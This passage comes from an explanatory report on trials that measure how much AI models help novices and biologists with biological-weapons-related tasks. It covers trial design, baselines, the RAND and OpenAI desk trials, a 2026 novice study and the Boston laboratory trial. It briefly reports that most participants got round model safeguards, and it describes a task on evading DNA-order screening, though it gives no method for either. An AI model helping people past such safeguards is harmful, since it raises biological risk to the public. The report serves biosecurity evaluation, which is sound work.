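Because participants know which arm they are in, their expectations can affect how hard they try. People with AI may persist because they expect it to work, and people without it may feel discouraged from the start. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Boston trial, the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI arm became less convinced. Discouragement among people without AI would inflate the measured uplift, and disappointment among people with it would reduce it. Blinded scoring doesn't solve this, because expectations affect the work being scored.

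Strict rules for the comparison group can also exaggerate uplift. The Boston participants in both arms couldn't ask anyone for advice, online or in person, but the AI arm could question a model. A real attacker without AI might post on a forum or pay someone with the right skills. A trial would measure what the model adds more accurately if both arms had every ordinary source of help and only one had the model. But contamination would then be harder to prevent, because a forum member could pass on a chatbot's answer to someone in the arm without AI.

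Scoring is another risk in desk trials. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores by making answers more fluent or wordy, without improving the ability the trial is meant to measure. Hiding which group wrote each answer helps only partly, because markers may recognise AI-written text. Measuring a physical outcome, such as a count of living cells, avoids this problem.

### Time, motivation and missing steps

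A short trial can distort the result in either direction. If the work takes longer than the trial, both arms fail and the trial misses any uplift. If AI mainly makes people faster, more of the AI arm will finish before the deadline, and a gain in speed may look like a gain in ability. The internet arm might catch up given a few more months. The Boston sessions added up to at most 156 hours, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home, whereas an attacker might have years.

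Paid volunteers also differ from motivated attackers. The Boston organisers paid by the hour and gave a bonus for completing the trial, so participants earned money even when they made little progress. A determined attacker would probably check the model's answers more carefully and try again more often, in which case the trial understates uplift. But the attacker would also work harder without AI, and if that effort alone would have been enough to succeed, the trial overstates uplift. The interviewees who studied AI in law had a milder version of this problem, because practising lawyers cost too much and they recruited law students instead.

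Simplified tasks can hide uplift by leaving out parts of the real work where the model helps, such as planning. They can also exaggerate the danger by leaving out a step that would stop the attacker anyway. Getting materials might be such a step, and the Boston trial left it out. Even without such gaps, a trial covers only one route to a harm, and as one of Paskov's interviewees noted, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

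To cover more routes, interviewees proposed a shared library of tasks that many research groups could use. When a company releases a new model to some customers before others for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers may also get some results by comparing the two groups, without recruiting anyone. This method suits questions about productivity better than questions about weapons.

Readers often can't check for these flaws. One interviewee complained that when companies publish documents with a model, they may not say whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving approved readers a fuller report and the public a shorter one when the details are sensitive.

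### Compared with what?

Even a perfectly run trial can mislead if its baseline doesn't fit the decision. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with only the internet, 12% with a company's previous model, 14% with a rival's open-weight model and 15% with the company's new model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the internet alone, 3 over the previous model and 1 over the rival's model.

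| Baseline | Question the trial answers | Risk ratio | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | What does this model add for someone with no AI? | 3.0 | about 150 |
| Previous model | What does this release add to the company's existing product? | 1.25 | about 2,200 |
| Rival open-weight model | What does it add to what anyone can already download? | 1.07 | about 21,000 |

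Comparing a new model with the previous one hides most of the uplift if a regulator wants to know how far AI has changed the danger overall. But for a company that wants to know what one more release will change, an internet-only baseline exaggerates the uplift, because few attackers would now use only a search engine.

Developers don't agree on a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The paper notes a similar rule in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. That works when the existing system is acceptably safe, but nobody has shown that earlier AI models are.

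Microsoft's framework takes account of open-weight models that are already available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes one company's judgement depend on how much risk other companies accept. There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's approach because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere.

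Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth, every comparison with the previous model gives a risk ratio of only 1.2, but five releases raise the success rate from 5% to more than 12%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models as a supplement but not as the only test. It adds that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A rival's closed model is therefore a weak justification for releasing an open one.

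A baseline with a fixed date avoids this drift. OpenAI's biology threshold refers to the tools of 2021, and its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, uses OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline. But researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial. Blocking chatbots gets them close, though the open web now contains a lot of AI-written text. If participants in the internet arm learn from it, the model's uplift will look smaller than it would have against the tools of 2021.

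## Biology trials done at a desk

Most published trials of AI help with biology are desk trials, in which participants give written answers that are graded by experts or against an answer key. The two best-known early trials, published in January 2024, found little or no effect, but a trial published two years later with stronger models found a large effect.

### Two early trials and how people read them

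Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, recruited researchers for RAND to play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three each wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and the overall score was a geometric mean:

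viability = √(biology score × operational score)

A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 overall, compared with 5 under an ordinary average. The lower score is appropriate because an attack fails if either the operations or the biology fails.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams that also had a chatbot averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan came close to being workable.

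Twelve plans are too few to measure a modest effect with much precision. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The judges discussed the plans before settling their scores, and this lowered the average score by more than half a point, over twice the measured effect of AI.

Differences between teams also mattered more than access to a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all of which had access to AI. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third team had experienced chatbot users with no background in biology or operations. It got the highest score, 5.24, mainly because its members read published research carefully, though their plan did not go through the judges' discussion. One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed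 questions that its users went back to search engines, so the trial tested that model's safeguards as much as its knowledge.

Days later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, which tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked on five tasks covering the stages of an attack, and graders scored their answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

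*Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, a news summary, reports that only the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 with limited safeguards. The students may have gained less than the biologists because their version refused more, rather than because they had less expertise.

That summary's headline reported an inconclusive gain as no gain, and so did the title of a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* similarly described RAND's result as negative and worth spreading, but warned that it was sensitive to who was in each team. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised RAND's own claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the researchers had tested only the ability to write a plan. The RAND report is more careful in places, acknowledging that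 the trial did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

### A fourfold gain on hard questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, used the much stronger models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants with AI could switch between models and compare their answers. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered six sets of written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did two sets of computer-based design tasks. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a typical written question and up to 13 hours for the longest design task.

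The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. Starting from the internet group's adjusted accuracy of about 5%, the calculation is:

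0.05 ÷ 0.95 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, which is a success rate of about 18%

The risk ratio is therefore closer to 3.5 than to 4.16. If the starting rate was 5%, the interval puts the success rate with AI between 12% and 27%. That is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong.

The average covers very different results.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | novices without AI 5.1%; experts 22.2% |
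| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | novices without AI 10.4%; experts 31.0%; average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | experts 32.5%; models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many disciplines) | 27.8% | best model alone 21.1% |
| DNA fragment design | 77.8% | novices without AI 16.7% |
| Long virology design task | 53.4% | novices without AI 58.2% |

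Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, while novices had 90 minutes on the three tests in the table with expert scores. Experts would probably have done better with more time. The two groups of novices worked under the same limits, so time can't explain the gap between them.

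The long virology design task was the only task set that showed no gain. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so participants did not need a model to find it. If finding the right source is a large part of what AI contributes, a trial that provides the source will show little uplift. Nobody in either group scored any points on one of the other design tasks, which involved getting past the checks on DNA orders.

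Some features of the design may have inflated the gain. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next, instead of being randomly assigned. This cancels out differences in ability, but working without a model on every other task may have discouraged people who were used to having one. Some participants had experience of testing or prompting language models, so they were probably better at using AI than most novices. At least one wasn't a complete beginner in biology, and wrote in their notes about relying on "past wet lab work".

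The trial is also the source of the claim that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting round safeguards. The figure comes from an AI model that searched participants' notes for complaints. People who didn't mention a problem were counted as having had none. The same method found mentions of model refusals in the notes of 22% of the group *without* AI, so the 89.6% is a rough indication at best.

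### Where the help gets lost

On most of the question sets, novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, while o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% alone on the full set of questions. Novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but only by about one question out of the 18 used in the trial, and a few participants found questions from that test posted online in full.

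Part of the gap arises because participants couldn't tell which model was best. On the human pathogen test, they scored roughly as well as the average model, which is the expected result of picking a model at random for each question and copying its answer. Disagreement between models also made the choice harder. The notes suggest that about half the participants with AI were unsure which model to believe, and 83% tried to check what a model had told them. A novice who checks an expert-level answer may well reject a correct one, and in this trial people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

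A much larger trial in medicine shows in detail how people can fail to benefit from a model's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

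The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group without an assigned model did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in under 44.2%, about the same as the group without an assigned model.

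Bean and colleagues then searched the conversations to see where the information had disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because users often left out symptoms or the model misunderstood them. Users then failed to include many of the correct suggestions in their final answers. Averaged over the three models, the losses work out roughly as follows:

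95% (model alone) × 0.72 (after the user describes the problem) × 0.50 (after the user chooses an answer) ≈ 34%

This is approximate, since a few users may have named a correct condition that the model never mentioned. Still, more of the loss seems to have come after the model had suggested a correct condition. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

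A closer reading of 30 conversations showed how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

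Neither of the two substitutes for human participants, medical exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these failures. The models did well on exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring over 80% where people using them scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it had trouble with different scenarios from those that real people found difficult.

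The size of the loss probably doesn't apply to biological weapons. The participants were members of the public who received £2.25 each and had no personal stake in the answer, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher benchmark scores alone would eliminate the loss. The trial shows that the loss can be large enough to cancel the benefit of an accurate model. The loss was much smaller in the biology trial, perhaps because those participants had hours to work and started from a complete written question that they could paste into the chat. Of those participants, 80% asked for a direct answer, apparently by pasting in the question or doing something close to it.

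### Twenty novices and two open-weight models

Novices lose more when they have to write a whole plan. In 2026 Reflection AI reported a trial that compared its new open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria and gave extra credit for getting further through the steps in order.

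Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56 and the other nine averaged about 1.

Reflection AI says that the sample was too small for firm estimates and that the difference was not statistically significant. It adds that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory and that results for one virus may not apply to other threats. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI, so it could show only whether one model helped more than the other.

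The conclusion also doesn't account for the person who scored 56. With one high scorer among ten people, the true rate of high scorers could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If a model helps most people very little and a few people a great deal, those few matter most to an assessment of danger, but averages and medians don't show them. Researchers would need to know what this person did differently and whether the person would have done as well with a search engine.

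The gap between the two models may also reflect refusals. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Their knowledge was similar, with both scoring about 60% on the human pathogen questions, roughly twice the expert reference. Yet almost all the novices who used the models scored zero.

### How the task and the participants change the result

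In the biology desk trials, the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. Novices gained most on questions with a fixed answer. Gains on open-ended plans were smaller or less certain with the models of 2023 and early 2024, and most novices in the Beam trial scored zero even with the newest open-weight models.

Trained people seem to get more help from AI with planning. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic ran with 33 PhD-level biologists before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, those with AI scored an average of 64% for planning a catastrophic biological scenario, against 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though no plan was fully workable. A biologist may recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next, whereas the medical participants lost most of the AI's help at those two points.

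Training does not always protect people from a model's mistakes. The biologist Kevin Esvelt ran a small trial in 2025 in which graduate-trained biologists predicted the consequences of an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, apparently because the models' false statements misled them. The difference was not significant, but it fits the idea that expertise helps mainly within a person's own field.

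The models in these comparisons also differ, not just the participants. The RAND teams used chatbots from summer 2023, and Anthropic's biologists used a model from 2026, so better models could explain much of the difference between the two results. The scoring differed as well. To separate the effects, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same task and the same version of a model. OpenAI's 2024 trial came close, but its novices and experts used different versions of GPT-4. Anthropic has also run planning trials with less experienced people, including one that influenced its decision on Claude Opus 4.

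### Is a desk trial just a benchmark taken by people?

A desk trial may add little to a benchmark if it only has a person use the model to answer the same questions. Much of the 2026 novice trial did this, taking its written questions from benchmarks along with any flaws in them. Participants with AI also wrote longer notes in a style typical of language models, which suggests that they copied some of the text.

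Testers can't replace participants by subtracting something from a model's score for human error, because they wouldn't know how much to subtract. On the human pathogen test, novices matched the average model. On LAB-Bench, they scored 18 points lower than models alone, and in the medical trial the loss was about 60 points. Nothing in the models' own scores predicted these differences.

A desk trial also measures what people can do without AI, which a model's benchmark score doesn't measure. Novices with ample time and a search engine got only about 5% of the virology questions right, so the answers were not easy to find. Participants also recorded their best answer every half hour. On most task sets, the scores of those with AI kept rising while the scores of those without it barely changed. A benchmark that allows one reply per question wouldn't measure that improvement.

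The objection is weaker against trials in which participants write plans, because they have to decide what to ask. But these trials have no answer key, so judges estimate whether a plan would work. Nobody carries the plan out, so a fluent plan might score well even if one mistake would make it fail.

Even an accurate score for a design task may not predict what happens when the task is part of a larger job. In the novice trial, AI raised success at designing DNA fragments from 17% to 78%. In the Boston laboratory trial, where participants used some of the same models, wrong advice about fragments was a common problem. However, the tasks were not identical, and participants in the novice trial could program and had a precisely stated problem.

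## Biology trials done in a laboratory

Participants in a laboratory trial have to carry out a model's advice themselves, and the cells, DNA or virus they produce shows whether the advice worked. Few researchers have run such a trial. When Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier laboratory studies, they found only pilots of ten people or fewer and studies of short tasks. Their own trial in Boston, with 153 people over eight weeks, is the largest made public.

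### What the Boston novices achieved

Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. From late June to late August 2025 they worked alone, four hours a day on weekdays, on five tasks:

- pipetting, or measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA to match a given design
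- virus production, or getting cells to make a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three. The organisers used unrelated materials for each task, so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

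Five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The next table compares the actual success rates with those that Hong and colleagues expected from pilot simulations when they planned the trial. The actual rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

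| Task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

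Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was statistically significant, at 80% against 62.5%. This is weaker evidence than the main analysis because it excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

### How much the null result rules out

In the internet arm, the organisers' forecast for cell culture was almost exactly right, but they expected more than three times as many successes as they got for cloning and virus production. Since a participant had to succeed at all three core tasks to complete the sequence, the two overestimates together made the forecast for the whole sequence far too high.

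This is why the trial had little statistical power to detect a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling. The trial would have needed about 350 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm would have been ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%.

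The trial gives strong evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make most novices, or even one in six, capable of the core tasks in eight weeks. If AI had raised novices' true success rate to 40%, as the organisers expected, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been practically impossible. Even at a true rate of 16%, so few successes would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The trial gives little evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

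Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the estimates for tasks with few successes also use data from the others. It also allows for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the model's assumptions hold. The upper limit is the same as in the main result by coincidence. The model gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at all and a small chance that it more than triples the success rate.

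The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they preregistered. Still, it uses much more of the data, and a modest benefit fits the results better than no benefit or a large one.

The AI arm also did better on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site's shorter account reports 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few people who started well would put the AI arm ahead at every later step. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and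 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Getting further matters if the person has more time, because an attacker who is stuck near the end of a task after eight weeks can carry on, unlike a trial participant. But most of the AI arm's lead came from starting more tasks and getting through the early stages, and it did not lead to more finished work by the deadline.

### What forecasters expected

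Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of them from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
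|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected too much from AI, and the virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated novices. They thought almost a third of untrained people would manage the core tasks with only the internet. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 1.3 times their median for novices with only the internet, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' ratio was 2. The virologists do this work every day and may have forgotten how hard it is to learn alone. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be partly chance.

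The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues report these figures, but write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

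The change was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The range narrowed in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the result and each other's forecasts.

A positive result would have changed their estimates more. They gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet arm succeeded, and 1.3% when asked to imagine one in which half of all participants succeeded. This asymmetry is reasonable because the trial had low power, so chance could explain a null result much more easily than a fivefold gain.

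The forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these predictions before anyone had worked out in detail why participants had failed.

### Wrong fragments

In a reanalysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues closely examined the cloning task, the only one on which the AI arm did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which DNA fragments to join from a supplied set and how to join them. A person or a model can make both decisions from the written sequences alone, so an AI model should have been especially useful here.

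In the original data, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) produced the correct DNA, so a lack of practical skill seemed the natural explanation for the failures.

But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments that included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right fragments but joined them by an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

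The 77 people in the AI arm therefore divide as follows:

| Outcome on the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments or method | 31 |
| Used a workable combination but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More people failed at a decision they could have made on paper than at the laboratory work that followed. Transcripts of their conversations show that the models often gave them the wrong answer.

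The 41% is uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The people who found a workable combination may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. On the most favourable assumption, correct advice would have given all 60 a workable combination and 41% of them would have succeeded. About 25 people in the AI arm (32%) would then have completed the cloning task instead of 12, compared with 18% of the internet arm, so the trial might well have found a significant benefit on this task.

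Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 do better on the same decisions, recommending the correct fragments and method where the earlier models did not. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters because novices wrote the questions in the trial.

However, choosing from a supplied set is easier than planning a cloning project from scratch. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether frontier models could produce a complete experimental plan. The models could do many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a plan that would work. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a similar weakness in models released up to October 2025. Those models could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to put them together in the right order.

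The failed plans in *BenchBench-Cloning* would be especially bad for a novice. A typical one looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistake. The researchers think models could catch many of these errors by checking their own plans as an experienced biologist would. If so, developers may be able to remove this barrier fairly quickly.

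### Was practical skill the barrier?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. It has been the main reason to doubt that a chatbot could help a novice make a weapon, since a chatbot can supply only what someone has written down or shown. Some people thought the Boston result confirmed this doubt.

The results across the tasks don't fit very well with the explanation that practical skill was the main barrier and AI could not supply it. If that were right, AI should have helped most with decisions on paper and least with handling cells. But the AI arm had its largest lead in cell culture, which biologists usually learn from a mentor because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It had no lead in cloning, the task with the most difficult decisions on paper. Over half of the internet arm also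 managed cell culture, with no teacher and no AI.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure without missing a step takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before, can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology do not require it.

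The pipetting results support them on the easiest skills. So few participants passed at first that on the second day the organisers introduced a lower standard to let people move on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the full standard.

Their evidence is less convincing for harder skills. They point to the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Nearly all of these people had teachers and colleagues to ask as well as equipment, whereas the Boston participants had only the equipment, and about 94% of them did not complete the core tasks. The claim about the simplest route to harm also needs separate evidence. The Boston virus cannot reproduce by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza, so the trial can't show what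 making a dangerous virus would require.

Several findings from Boston suggest that a lack of practical skill held people back. Of the 29 who had a workable combination in the cloning task, 17 still failed. Only 18% of the AI arm succeeded at virus production, and bad advice about fragments can't explain that, because the organisers supplied the DNA. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some techniques better by watching than by reading. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

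Models have trouble with unwritten knowledge too. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse at tasks that depended on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. A novice would have the most trouble making up for that weakness.

Another reason bad advice can't be the whole explanation is that the internet arm received no AI advice, and 82% of its members still failed the cloning task. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates, so people without AI also found it hard to decide what to request. The barrier at that stage was knowledge, which the models of 2025 failed to supply but those of 2026 probably could.

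Both barriers were therefore real, and they applied at different points. Better models should remove most of the first. Practical skill will take longer to acquire, but the trial lasted only about four working weeks, so it can't show whether a novice would still be stuck after a year of practice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The Boston trial is evidence that models of that year could not guide an ordinary novice through even the harmless version in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about the motivated users Brent and McKelvey had in mind, because its participants were paid by the hour.

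### Other laboratory evidence

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a larger difference than the Boston trial, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, staff with no laboratory experience had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure in research. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

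Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and makes the final totals hard to interpret.

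The researchers' observations during the study are more useful than the totals. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Written answers from o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that reading the long answers slowed their work. A test that puts written questions to a model would not have revealed either problem.

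The researchers concluded that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps and where it fails, because people and tasks vary too much for a significance test to be worthwhile. The reanalysis of the Boston trial partly supports this, since the notebooks and transcripts explained more than the main result did. But the trial needed a randomly assigned comparison group to show that people in the AI arm did no better at cloning than people with a search engine.

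They also recommended tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, since otherwise there is no room for AI to improve the results. The Boston trial went too far in this direction, with tasks so hard that hardly anyone finished them even with AI. They also proposed dividing the work so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. This would have helped in Boston, where participants could not try virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture.

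The UK AI Security Institute has published less about its laboratory work. The best-known figure from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI scored each plan out of ten for feasibility, then checked a selection in the laboratory to validate the scores. This makes the result stronger than one based only on graders' opinions, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the plans could have carried them out.

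Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* blurred that distinction by reporting that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan and that the institute had tested this in a real laboratory. The figure is also an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates.

Transformer also quotes the institute's statement, based on internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI. This is compatible with the Boston result, in which four novices with AI succeeded at all the core tasks, as did five without it. To show uplift, a study has to establish how many more people succeed with AI than without it. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this research.

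A repeat of the Boston trial with current models would be the most direct test of whether better advice leads to more success. Active Site has committed to repeating the method, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The first trial will make the next one easier to plan and interpret. Luca Righetti argued in a METR post that one of the Boston trial's main contributions was to establish how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

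### Novices or trained people?

All of this evidence concerns people with little or no laboratory training, and they may be the wrong people to test. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. A senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. People like these already have most of the skills, so a model may need to fill only a few gaps.

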